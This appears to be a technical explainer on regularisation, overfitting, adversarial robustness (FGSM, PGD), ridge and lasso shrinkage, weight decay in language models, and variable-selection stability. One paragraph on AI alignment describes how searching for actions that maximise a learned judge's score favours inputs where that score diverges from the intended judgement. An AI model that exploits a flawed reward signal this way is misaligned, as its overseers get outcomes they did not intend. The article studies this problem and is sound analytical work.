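# Regularisation, generalisation and robust features: does reducing overfitting make a model rely on better cues?

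## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Regularisation is any constraint, penalty or training choice that limits how closely a machine-learning model fits its training data. It is usually used to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training examples and then does worse on new examples. A penalty on large weights is a standard example.

People often argue for a stronger claim in three steps. First, regularisation reduces overfitting. Second, a model that overfits less has fewer accidental patterns to rely on, so it must rely on more robust features. Third, relying on more robust features makes the model harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. If all three steps hold, a developer who regularises well also gets resistance to attack with little or no extra work, and good results on new data are a sign of that resistance.

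The three steps are separate claims, however, and each can hold where the others fail. A penalty can be so heavy that the model misses real patterns along with the accidental ones. A cue can be real, present in every new sample as well as the training data, yet so faint that a tiny change to the input removes it. A model can rely on such a cue without overfitting. "Sturdy" is also ambiguous, because a feature that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand another.

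### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the standard definitions with mangoes. A buyer at the Groningen market wants to predict whether a mango is good from two numbers, its colour (dark green to dark brown) and its softness (rock hard to mushy), and has a record of mangoes bought and tasted earlier. A classifier h is any rule that turns the two numbers into a verdict. Its training error, L_S(h), is the share of mangoes in the recorded sample S that the rule gets wrong. Its true risk, L_D(h), is the probability that it gets a fresh mango wrong, when the fresh mango comes at random from the same source D as the recorded ones. The generalisation gap is the distance between the two:

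gap = |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|

Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody knows D. Practitioners estimate it with the test error, the share of mistakes on examples that they kept out of training. A test error well above the training error is the usual symptom of overfitting. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes the classical expectation behind the first step of the chain, which is that theory suggests a model with many parameters needs some form of regularisation to keep the difference between training and test error small.

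A model with a small gap can still be poor. For example, a rule that gets 20% of mangoes wrong both in the record and at the stall has no gap. A model can also have a very low true risk and still fail badly on inputs that the source almost never produces, because true risk is an average over random draws from one source. A low true risk therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs chosen by an attacker or on mangoes from another market, which is a different source.

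### Three things that "robust feature selection" can mean

A feature is an input variable, or any function of the input, that a model uses as a cue. Softness is one example. In a photograph, a feature may be a pointed ear or a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. "Selecting robust features" can mean quite different things, which the example of the mango buyer illustrates.

One meaning is that the choice of variables is stable across samples. Suppose the buyer records thirty properties of each mango and lets an algorithm pick the useful ones. If a second basket from the same stall leads to the same picks, selection stability is high. If the algorithm picks softness every time but switches between stalk length and weight from basket to basket, its choice between those two depends partly on chance.

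Researchers who study attacks instead call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after small, deliberate perturbations. A seller who knows the buyer's rule might rub a little dye into the fruit's skin. If a barely visible change of shade turns the verdict from "bad" to "good", colour is a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label on untouched fruit but fails after a small, deliberate change. Softness would be a robust feature, because the seller cannot alter it much without spoiling the fruit.

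In the remaining sense, a robust feature still predicts the label when the data change. For example, another market sells a variety that stays green when ripe, so colour no longer predicts quality there, even though nobody has tampered with anything. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data change is a spurious feature.

The method might well select colour in every basket from Groningen, which is perfect selection stability, and colour could still fail under the dye and in the other market. So showing that a regulariser makes the choice of variables more stable is not enough to show that it makes the model harder to attack.

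### Norms, budgets and attacks

The size of a change is usually measured with a norm. For example, the vector (0.3, −0.4, 0) could represent a change to three pixels. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7. Its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 0.4. The same norms measure the size of a model's weights. The ridge penalty is proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the lasso penalty is proportional to their ℓ1 norm.

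The choice of norm matters more than the three-pixel case suggests. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in both. A limit of 0.1 in ℓ∞ therefore allows the small change to every pixel but not the large change to one pixel, while a limit of 1 in ℓ2 does the reverse.

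An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two panda pictures that people cannot tell apart, only one of which the network labels correctly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right after an attack within the budget.

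The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of two attacks that recur throughout the literature. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it. FGSM computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. It then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

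Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step takes the input outside the budget, PGD moves it to the nearest point inside.

PGD is the stronger of the two, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a reason to think it is close to the best attack that uses only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that limit.

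The size of the budget is a matter of judgement. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, because that is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, because each pixel there encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. At that budget, FGSM raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

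### Where the belief came from

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, describe a common belief that good generalisation to new data and robustness to small perturbations occur together. The belief is intuitive because a tiny change to a photograph does not change what it shows, so a model that has learned the category should still classify the photograph the same way.

There was also theory that seemed to point the same way. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm robust if one can divide the space of possible examples into K cells, fixed in advance, so that the trained model's loss on any training example differs by at most some amount a from its loss on any other example in the same cell. For n independent training examples and a largest possible loss M, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

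|expected loss − training loss| ≤ a + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

An algorithm that behaves similarly on neighbouring examples therefore generalises, as long as K is small compared with n. They also prove that a weaker notion of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation, which sounds very like the common belief stated as a theorem.

Xu and Mannor's definition of robustness concerns neighbours of training examples, whereas an attacker usually starts from a test input, which may have no training example in its cell. Their theorem also needs the number of cells, K, to be small. Once K reaches the number of training examples, n, the bound exceeds the maximum loss, M, and carries no information. A grid that only halves the range of each MNIST pixel already has 2^784 cells, against 60,000 training images, so a grid fine enough to capture invisible changes has far too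 many cells for the theorem to help. The argument also needs good generalisation to imply robustness, but the theorem infers generalisation from robustness. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), which reviews bounds of this type, notes that a model with good generalisation need not come from a robust algorithm.

Xu and Mannor also distinguish robustness from stability, which requires that removing a single training example leave the learned rule nearly the same. This is similar to the distinction between choosing the same variables across training samples and relying on a feature that remains useful when the input is altered.

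In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. This was surprising because, as they state, a network that generalises well on object recognition would be expected to withstand small perturbations, which cannot change an object's category. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs it had classified correctly as "ostrich", with an average change per pixel of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less damaging. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled.

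If adversarial examples resulted from overfitting to one training sample, a network trained on a different sample should not misclassify them. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common and training networks on each. Adversarial examples built against a network from one half produced 5.9% errors in a network of the same design from the other half, while random noise of about the same size produced 2.4%. When they enlarged the perturbations to a typical change of 0.1 per pixel, the error rates were 43% for adversarial examples and 2.7% for noise. They concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to a particular model or training set. The enlarged perturbations support that conclusion much better than the original ones, for which the error rate was only 3.5 percentage points higher than for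 noise.

Their measurements on MNIST also show how much the meaning of "generalising well" matters. The last column gives the average change per pixel needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero, so a higher figure means the model is harder to fool.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
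| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |

In the linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on the weights closed the gap between training and test error and more than doubled the size of the change an attacker needs to fool them. The chain predicts both effects, but test error also nearly tripled. The networks made far fewer mistakes on new digits than any of the linear classifiers, yet were about as easy to fool as the most lightly penalised one. These results give some support to the belief if we judge generalisation by the gap, but provide a counterexample if we judge it by accuracy on new data. The networks differ from the linear models in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

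Szegedy and colleagues did not resolve how a network that generalises well can be confused by inputs that look the same as ordinary ones. They guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. The definition of true risk allows this.

Other early explanations blamed overfitting, or more exactly extreme nonlinearity combined with too little regularisation and model averaging. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected these explanations. They reported that dropout (switching off units at random during training), pretraining and model averaging did not significantly reduce vulnerability, which they attributed to networks behaving too much like linear models. However, according to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a network's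 output is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the input. This finding does not show that overfitting is the cause, but it casts doubt on the linear explanation for deep networks.

This problem also concerns writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with excellent test results to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up only on natural data. A model that passes its tests for recognising birds may have learned to recognise some other set of images that coincides with birds on the test set. This hardly matters in a photo album, but it matters much more if developers use a learned model to judge which actions of an AI system are good, and then search an enormous number of possible actions for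 the one with the highest score. Even without an attacker, such a search favours the unusual inputs on which the learned cue and the intended one lead to different judgements.

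## How regularisation reduces overfitting

### The bias-variance trade-off

The classical account of regularisation concerns what would happen if the training data had come out differently. Suppose the mango buyer now predicts a taste score instead of a verdict, and imagine that he could collect his record of mangoes many times over and fit a new model to each record. The models would disagree about any given new mango, because each record contains different accidents. The variance of the method is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. Its bias is the distance between that average and the true value. Under squared error these combine as

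expected error = variance + bias² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the random noise in the taste scores, which no model can predict.

A model that fits chance patterns in its training data has high variance, because those patterns change with every sample. Regularisation lowers the variance by constraining the model, but it adds bias because the model then fits real patterns less closely too. Test error improves when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated linear model with 54 variables, only 100 observations, and a signal with 3.3 times the variance of the noise. Without a penalty, the fitted coefficients are "wild but unbiased". A well-chosen ridge penalty brings them much closer to the true values and gives the lowest prediction error.

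### What the ridge penalty shrinks

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where each row of X holds the inputs for one training example, y holds the scores, and λ is the penalty strength. Its effect is easiest to see after a change of coordinates. Mangoes get browner and softer as they ripen, so colour and softness mostly rise together. Most of the variation in the buyer's record therefore lies along a "ripeness" direction, in which both numbers rise, and little of it lies along a "mismatch" direction, in which colour rises while softness falls. The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions of this kind for any data matrix and gives each one a singular value s. If the inputs have mean zero, s² is the sum of the squared positions of the training examples along that direction, so a small s² means that the data vary little there.

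In these coordinates the problem splits into a separate small problem for each direction. If z is the part of y that goes with the direction and b is its coefficient, ridge minimises

(z − s·b)² + λb²

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = s·z / (s² + λ). Without the penalty, the answer would be z/s, the least-squares coefficient. Ridge therefore multiplies the least-squares coefficient by

s² / (s² + λ)

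The noise in z has variance σ², so the least-squares coefficient has noise variance σ²/s². Ridge multiplies that variance by the square of the same factor. With λ = 10, the two mango directions might come out like this:

| | Ripeness (s² = 100) | Mismatch (s² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coefficient that ridge keeps | 91% | 9% |
| Noise variance without penalty | 0.01σ² | σ² |
| Noise variance with penalty | 0.008σ² | 0.008σ² |

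The penalty barely changes the coefficient in the ripeness direction, which the record already determined well. In the mismatch direction, it reduces the noise variance to 1/121 of its unpenalised value, but it also reduces the average coefficient to 1/11 of the true coefficient, b*. The expected squared error of the mismatch coefficient is σ² without the penalty and (100b*² + σ²)/121 with it, so the penalty reduces the error if b* is smaller than about 1.1σ. If b* is 3σ, the penalty makes the error more than seven times larger.

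Ridge regression in effect assumes that the true coefficients are small. In Hastie's exact version of this assumption, the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The ridge estimate with λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance, is then the average coefficient vector given the data. Nobody knows τ² in practice, so people usually try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts held-out data best.

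The shrinkage factor depends on s and λ but not on the label. Ridge therefore suppresses directions in which the data vary little, whether or not they predict anything. This is a reasonable default because the sample contains little evidence about those directions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that when variables are highly correlated, small changes in the data can cause large changes in the least-squares coefficients, and that ridge stabilises the calculation by adding λ to every s². But a low-variance direction can also carry a real cue that recurs in every sample, and ridge will shrink that cue as heavily as noise. Ridge's treatment of low-variance directions matters for robustness because an attacker can push an input along them.

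### Other common regularisers

Unlike ridge, the lasso sets some weights exactly to zero. Several other regularisers add no penalty term but have nearly the same effect as ridge in linear models.

Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted the data as closely as it can. If gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero, each coefficient moves towards its least-squares value at a speed proportional to s², so the model learns high-variance directions first. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared this with ridge in the limit of very small steps. When they matched the training time t to the penalty by t = 1/λ, early stopping kept a share 1 − exp(−s²/λ) of each coefficient, in the units used above. At λ = 10, that is over 99.9% of the ripeness coefficient and 9.5% of the mismatch coefficient, against 91%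 and 9% for ridge. They proved, for linear least squares only, that the expected squared error of the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time, whatever the inputs.

Dropout forces the remaining units to make up for those that are switched off. In linear regression, the units are the input variables. Hastie shows that dropping each variable with probability φ, and scaling up the remaining ones to compensate, is equivalent on average to a ridge penalty that weights each squared coefficient by φ/(1 − φ) times that variable's sum of squares. If all the variables have the same variance, this is exactly ridge. If they are uncorrelated but have different variances, dropout multiplies every coefficient by 1 − φ, whereas ridge shrinks the coefficients of low-variance variables by a larger proportion.

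Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. Suppose the buyer has a record of 100 mangoes, copies each entry many times and adds random noise of variance 0.1 to both measurements in each copy. Averaged over the copies, the noise adds 100 × 0.1 = 10 to every s², as ridge does with λ = 10. For photographs, developers usually prefer small rotations, shifts and changes of colour, which leave a poodle recognisable. Hastie calls this a form of ridge only by analogy. Unlike a weight penalty, it also gives the model information about which changes should not affect the label.

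Label smoothing changes the training targets instead of the inputs. A classifier normally trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class, which it can approach only by continually widening the gap between that class's score and the others. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.1, the target becomes 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the rest. The classifier reaches that target when the correct score exceeds each of the others by ln 91, about 4.5, and a larger gap would increase the loss. This limits confidence, but it does not single out low-variance directions as ridge does.

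### Where the classical account falls short

On the classical account, a model that fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, should predict badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels, although random labels contain nothing that carries over to new images. Weight decay did not prevent the memorisation, as D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) note in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, and it improved test accuracy by only about 1–2% with the true labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Networks that can memorise noise despite a regulariser still generalise well when trained on real labels, so limited capacity cannot be the main reason they generalise.

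Test error can show double descent as a model gains parameters. It first falls and then rises, as the classical account predicts, but falls again once the parameters far outnumber the training examples. The ridge calculation explains the peak in the linear case. When there are about as many parameters as examples, the model can only just fit every example, and the data matrix usually has some singular values close to zero. A direction with s² = 0.01 gives a least-squares coefficient with noise variance 100σ². With many more parameters, there are many ways to fit the data exactly, and the solution with the smallest weights has a lower variance again. Ridge flattens the peak because its noise variance in any direction, σ²s²/(s² + λ)², cannot exceed σ²/(4λ), which is 0.025σ² at λ = 10.

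Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. In linear models, this can happen when the fitted noise spreads over many directions, each of which has little effect on the prediction for a typical new input. Intermediate cases are usually called tempered overfitting. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, give the example of a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. The rule makes no training errors, and with enough noisy data its test error approaches roughly twice the lowest error any rule could achieve.

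Ranade and Sahai also describe a linear problem in which good predictions require a bad fit to the training data. Their formulas cover the case of a single training example with label 1. Suppose its informative coordinate has a squared size of 100, and its other 1,000 coordinates, which are unrelated to the label, have a total squared size of 1,000. The smallest weights that fit the example exactly are a multiple of the example itself. They give the informative coordinate only 100/1,100, or 9%, of the weight it should have, and the test error is 0.83, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Weights ten times larger reduce the test error to 0.09, although the model then predicts 10 instead of 1 for the training example.

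In this problem the irrelevant coordinates already shrink the useful weight exactly as a ridge penalty of 1,000 would. Any further penalty makes matters worse, and the best predictor corresponds to λ = −990. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives a more general version for settings in which fitting with penalty λ comes close to ridge with penalty λ + λ_w, where λ_w is the shrinkage already present. With d real variables and true coefficients β*, the best penalty is

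λ_opt = dσ²/‖β*‖² − λ_w

The best penalty is zero or negative whenever the existing shrinkage is at least as strong as the ideal amount. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments on real data in which a negative penalty gave the best predictions.

These results concern standard error, and the best penalty can be different under attack. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear regression with many more variables than examples and no noise in the labels. They split the error into missing weight on the true signal and surplus weight on irrelevant directions. A stronger penalty increases the missing weight and reduces the surplus. Both contribute equally to standard error, and the best λ is close to zero. But an attacker can exploit the surplus, so it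 contributes more heavily to robust error, and the best λ is clearly positive. A developer who tunes λ on ordinary test data may therefore regularise too little for robustness.

### Weight decay in large modern networks

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, often in a single pass (or epoch) over a vast collection of text. A model that sees each passage once has little chance to memorise its accidents, yet developers still use weight decay, commonly with λ = 0.1. They usually apply it through the update rule

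W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

where W holds the weights, η is the learning rate, or step size, and U is the update that the optimiser computes from the gradient. AdamW, a standard optimiser, rescales the gradient for each weight separately but leaves the decay outside that rescaling. The rule is therefore not equivalent to adding a ridge penalty to the loss.

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay in modern networks is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing how training proceeds. In their image experiments, some runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, depending on their earlier learning rate. A limit on the size of the weights cannot explain that difference. They conjecture, with experimental support, that decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from vanishing and so preserves the randomness in the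 gradient steps. This randomness would then steer the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. In language models trained with nearly one pass through the data, they find that decay acts like a change in the learning rate and helps to keep low-precision arithmetic stable.

Apte (2026) takes a similar view in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*. For a simple loss (a/2)(w − c)², whose minimum is at c, gradient descent with constant decay settles at c · a/(a + λ). The factor a/(a + λ) is the ridge shrinkage factor with the curvature a in place of s². Such shrinkage is useful when the data are scarce and noisy, but it only adds error when overfitting is unlikely. Apte therefore reduced the decay as the learning rate fell. A language model with 932 million parameters trained this way took 264,000 steps to reach the best validation loss (the loss on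 held-out text) that the constant-decay run reached in 374,000.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, further weaken the link between small weights and a simple function. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) explains that shrinking the weights before such a layer barely changes the network's output. It also found that stronger weight decay caused more frequent sudden jumps in the training loss across five normalisation designs, so weight decay does not always stabilise training.

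Studies disagree on whether weight decay helps when a model is trained in a single pass over the data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion parameters, trained on 96 billion tokens, gained nothing from weight decay and progressed faster without it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that validation loss was lowest with λ between 0.5 and 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but with λ at 0.1 for a model trained on 140. The models in the first study saw about 96 tokens per parameter, so the length of training may explain part of the disagreement.

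Weight decay still serves its older role of reducing overfitting when text is scarce and developers repeat it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on only 200 million tokens. Under the usual recipe, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the number of passes. When they also tuned the decay, loss fell steadily with size, and the best λ for the two largest models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. This matches theory for linear regression, in which a well-tuned penalty removes the double-descent peak. Small models can also need heavy decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports values as high as 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model after many repetitions.

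Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the effect on overfitting directly. They trained hundreds of models and added a term for repetition to a standard formula for predicting loss. In its simplest form the term is

P · R · N/U

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, and P a coefficient that they fit to the results. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. It also raised the loss in single-pass training at every computing budget, which is the cost in bias that the classical account predicts. With 250 million unique tokens, strong decay became the better choice at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. These results are hard to square with the claim that decay is never useful as a regulariser, although they do not show by what mechanism it reduces overfitting.

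Han and colleagues found that the gap between validation and training loss shrank steadily as they increased weight decay, even when models trained for a single pass over the data. They measured this in one-billion-parameter models, where validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6. Above that value, both losses rose but training loss rose faster, so the gap kept shrinking while predictions on the validation data got worse.

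In the model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay (λ) from 0.1 to 0.3 or 1.0 made validation loss worse, but the model performed better after further training on reasoning tasks. Across the models Han and colleagues studied, stronger decay also made it easier for a simple linear classifier to read the topic or sentiment of a text from the network's internal signals. It reduced the rank of some attention matrices, which control how the model relates one token to another, so those matrices used fewer independent directions. Han and colleagues conjecture that this keeps the model from fitting noise and leaves it with patterns that apply more broadly. Their conjecture is close to the second step of the chain, from less overfitting to better features.

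## Which variables a penalty keeps, and how stable the choice is

Statisticians faced the second step of the chain long before deep networks, when choosing variables. A biologist may have measured thousands of genes and want to know which few affect a trait. If less overfitting led to better features, a penalty that improves predictions would also pick out the genes that affect the trait, and would pick the same ones when fitted to a fresh sample. Researchers can test both expectations in linear models, and partly settle them by proof.

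### Why the lasso sets weights to exactly zero

The lasso chooses the coefficients β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Its effect is easiest to see when the variables are uncorrelated and each has squared values that sum to 1. The problem then splits into a separate small problem for each variable, as it did for ridge. If z is the variable's least-squares coefficient, the lasso minimises

(z − b)² + λ|b|

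For positive b, the derivative is 2(b − z) + λ, which equals zero at b = z − λ/2. If z lies between 0 and λ/2, that point is negative, so the expression rises all the way from b = 0 and the minimum is exactly at zero. Negative values of z work the same way in mirror image. The resulting rule is called soft-thresholding:

b = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ/2, 0)

In the same setting, ridge gives b = z/(1 + λ), which is zero only if z is zero. With λ = 1, the lasso turns a coefficient of 3 into 2.5 and a coefficient of 0.4 into 0, while ridge turns them into 1.5 and 0.2.

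The lasso penalty grows at rate λ as soon as a coefficient b moves away from zero, so a variable with only a weak link to the label keeps a coefficient of zero. The ridge penalty grows at rate 2λb, which is almost nothing when b is near zero, so even a very weak link gives a variable some weight. For correlated variables, *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives the corresponding rule that a coefficient can be zero at the lasso solution only if moving it would reduce the squared error at a rate of λ or less.

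### Two nearly identical variables

Suppose the mango buyer measures softness with two gauges, A and B, whose readings have a correlation of 0.99. He fits one model to Monday's basket and another to Tuesday's. On Monday, gauge A tracks the taste scores slightly better than gauge B (the inner products with the scores are 1.01 and 0.99, on the scale used above). On Tuesday, the two figures are swapped. The table gives the fitted weights for λ = 0.2. The elastic net, which adds the lasso and ridge penalties, uses λ = 0.1 for each.

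| | Monday, gauge A | Monday, gauge B | Tuesday, gauge A | Tuesday, gauge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Elastic net | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Ridge | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The two weights add up to 0.91 in all six models, so the models give the same score to any mango on which the gauges agree. Only the lasso's list of variables changes completely from one day to the next.

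Because the gauges are near-copies, moving weight from one to the other hardly affects the fit. It does not change the lasso penalty either, since 0.91 + 0 equals 0.50 + 0.41, so a tiny difference between the baskets determines which gauge the lasso keeps. The ridge penalty is 0.91² = 0.83 when one gauge has all the weight and half that when the weight is split evenly, so ridge favours sharing. The elastic net also favours sharing because of its ridge part, while its lasso part still sets the weights of weak variables to zero.

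The buyer can accept the lasso switching from one gauge to the other as long as both gauges work. The choice matters more to a biologist who plans a year of experiments on whichever of two correlated genes the lasso happened to keep.

### When the lasso finds the right variables

When variables are near-copies of each other, the lasso's choice among them is arbitrary. Zhao and Yu worked out when more data fixes this. They assumed that a linear model generated the data and that only some of the p variables have non-zero true coefficients, then asked whether the lasso would keep exactly those relevant variables, with the right signs, as the number of examples grows.

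The answer depends mostly on the correlations between variables. Let C = XᵀX/n, where n is the number of examples. Let C₁₁ be the block of C that relates the relevant variables to one another, C₂₁ the block that relates the irrelevant variables to the relevant ones, and β₁ the true coefficients of the relevant variables. The irrepresentable condition is

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1 − η

for every irrelevant variable and some fixed η above zero. In words, take an irrelevant variable and predict it from the relevant ones by least squares. Add up the resulting coefficients, after reversing the sign of any that belongs to a variable with a negative true effect. The total must stay strictly between −1 and 1. An irrelevant variable that breaks this rule is too easy to "represent" with the relevant ones.

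Zhao and Yu illustrate the condition with three variables and 1,000 examples. The label depends on x₁ and x₂ only, and the third variable is

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. If the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 and the condition fails. The lasso then picks up the irrelevant x₃ before either of the others and never drops it. The penalty explains why: one unit of weight on x₃ does the work of two-thirds of a unit on x₁ plus two-thirds on x₂, which would cost a third more. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the total is zero, x₃ offers no such saving, and the lasso excludes it at a suitable λ.

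For a fixed number of variables, they prove that the condition is enough for the probability of a correct selection to approach 1 as the sample grows, and that a marginally weaker version, with "less than 1" in place of "at most 1 − η", is necessary. Where the weaker version fails, neither more data nor choosing the best λ for each sample with hindsight will bring that probability to 1. The coefficients can still approach their true values, so the weight on x₃ may shrink and the predictions may be excellent even though the list of selected variables stays wrong.

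The condition always holds if there is only one relevant variable and no other variable is perfectly correlated with it. With m relevant variables, it holds if every correlation is below 1/(2m − 1) by some fixed proportion, which for m = 5 means below about 0.11. Few observational data sets have correlations that low. To see how demanding the condition is in general, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of many combinations of sizes and counted how many satisfied it.

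| Number of variables | One in eight relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

These percentages are only a rough guide, because real data may not resemble random matrices. Still, they suggest that we can reasonably hope for a correct selection only when very few variables matter.

### Why a penalty tuned for prediction keeps too many variables

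Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, is the usual way to choose λ by how well it predicts held-out data. It tends to keep irrelevant variables, even when all the variables are uncorrelated, because the lasso shrinks every coefficient it keeps by the same λ/2. A λ large enough to exclude the irrelevant variables therefore also greatly shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones.

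Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated variables, of which 10 have large true coefficients and the other 90 have coefficients of zero, and the noise in each least-squares coefficient has a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold t = λ/2, each large coefficient contributes 1 + t² to the expected squared error. A threshold of 3 excludes nearly all the irrelevant variables but gives a total error of about 100. The threshold with the lowest error, 33, is about 1.14, and it keeps about 23 of the 90 irrelevant variables. These variables have small weights and do little harm to the predictions, so cross-validation does little to remove them.

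Correlations between variables make the problem worse. Zhao and Yu explain that when their condition fails, the lasso selects irrelevant variables because they resemble the relevant ones closely enough to compensate for the excessive shrinkage of the relevant variables' coefficients.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, show the effect on real measurements. Their data set records vitamin B2 production and the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They kept 6 genes intact, chosen at random from the 200 most closely associated with production, and shuffled the records of the other 4,082 across the samples. This destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and production but kept the correlations among those genes. The lasso with a cross-validated λ still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. As λ varied, only three of the six intact genes stood out from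 the shuffled ones.

So the λ that best limits overfitting, judged by error on new data, is generally not the one that gives the best list of variables. The second step of the chain therefore fails in this setting.

### Why a sparse algorithm cannot be stable

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves the more general result that no algorithm can be both sparse (using few variables) and stable. People commonly believe that both properties lead to good generalisation. The lasso is sparse, so it cannot have the stability of ridge, which is not sparse.

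"Stable" here means that changing one training example leaves the learned rule, though not necessarily the list of variables, almost the same, as Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues explain in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

The two gauges show how a sparse rule can break this requirement. Suppose gauge A reads 1 on a mango and gauge B, unusually, reads 0. Monday's lasso model gives the mango a score of 0.91 and Tuesday's gives it 0, while the two ridge models give it 0.50 and 0.41. The more alike the gauges are, the smaller the change in the data needed to move the lasso's weight from one to the other, and replacing one mango in the data can be enough.

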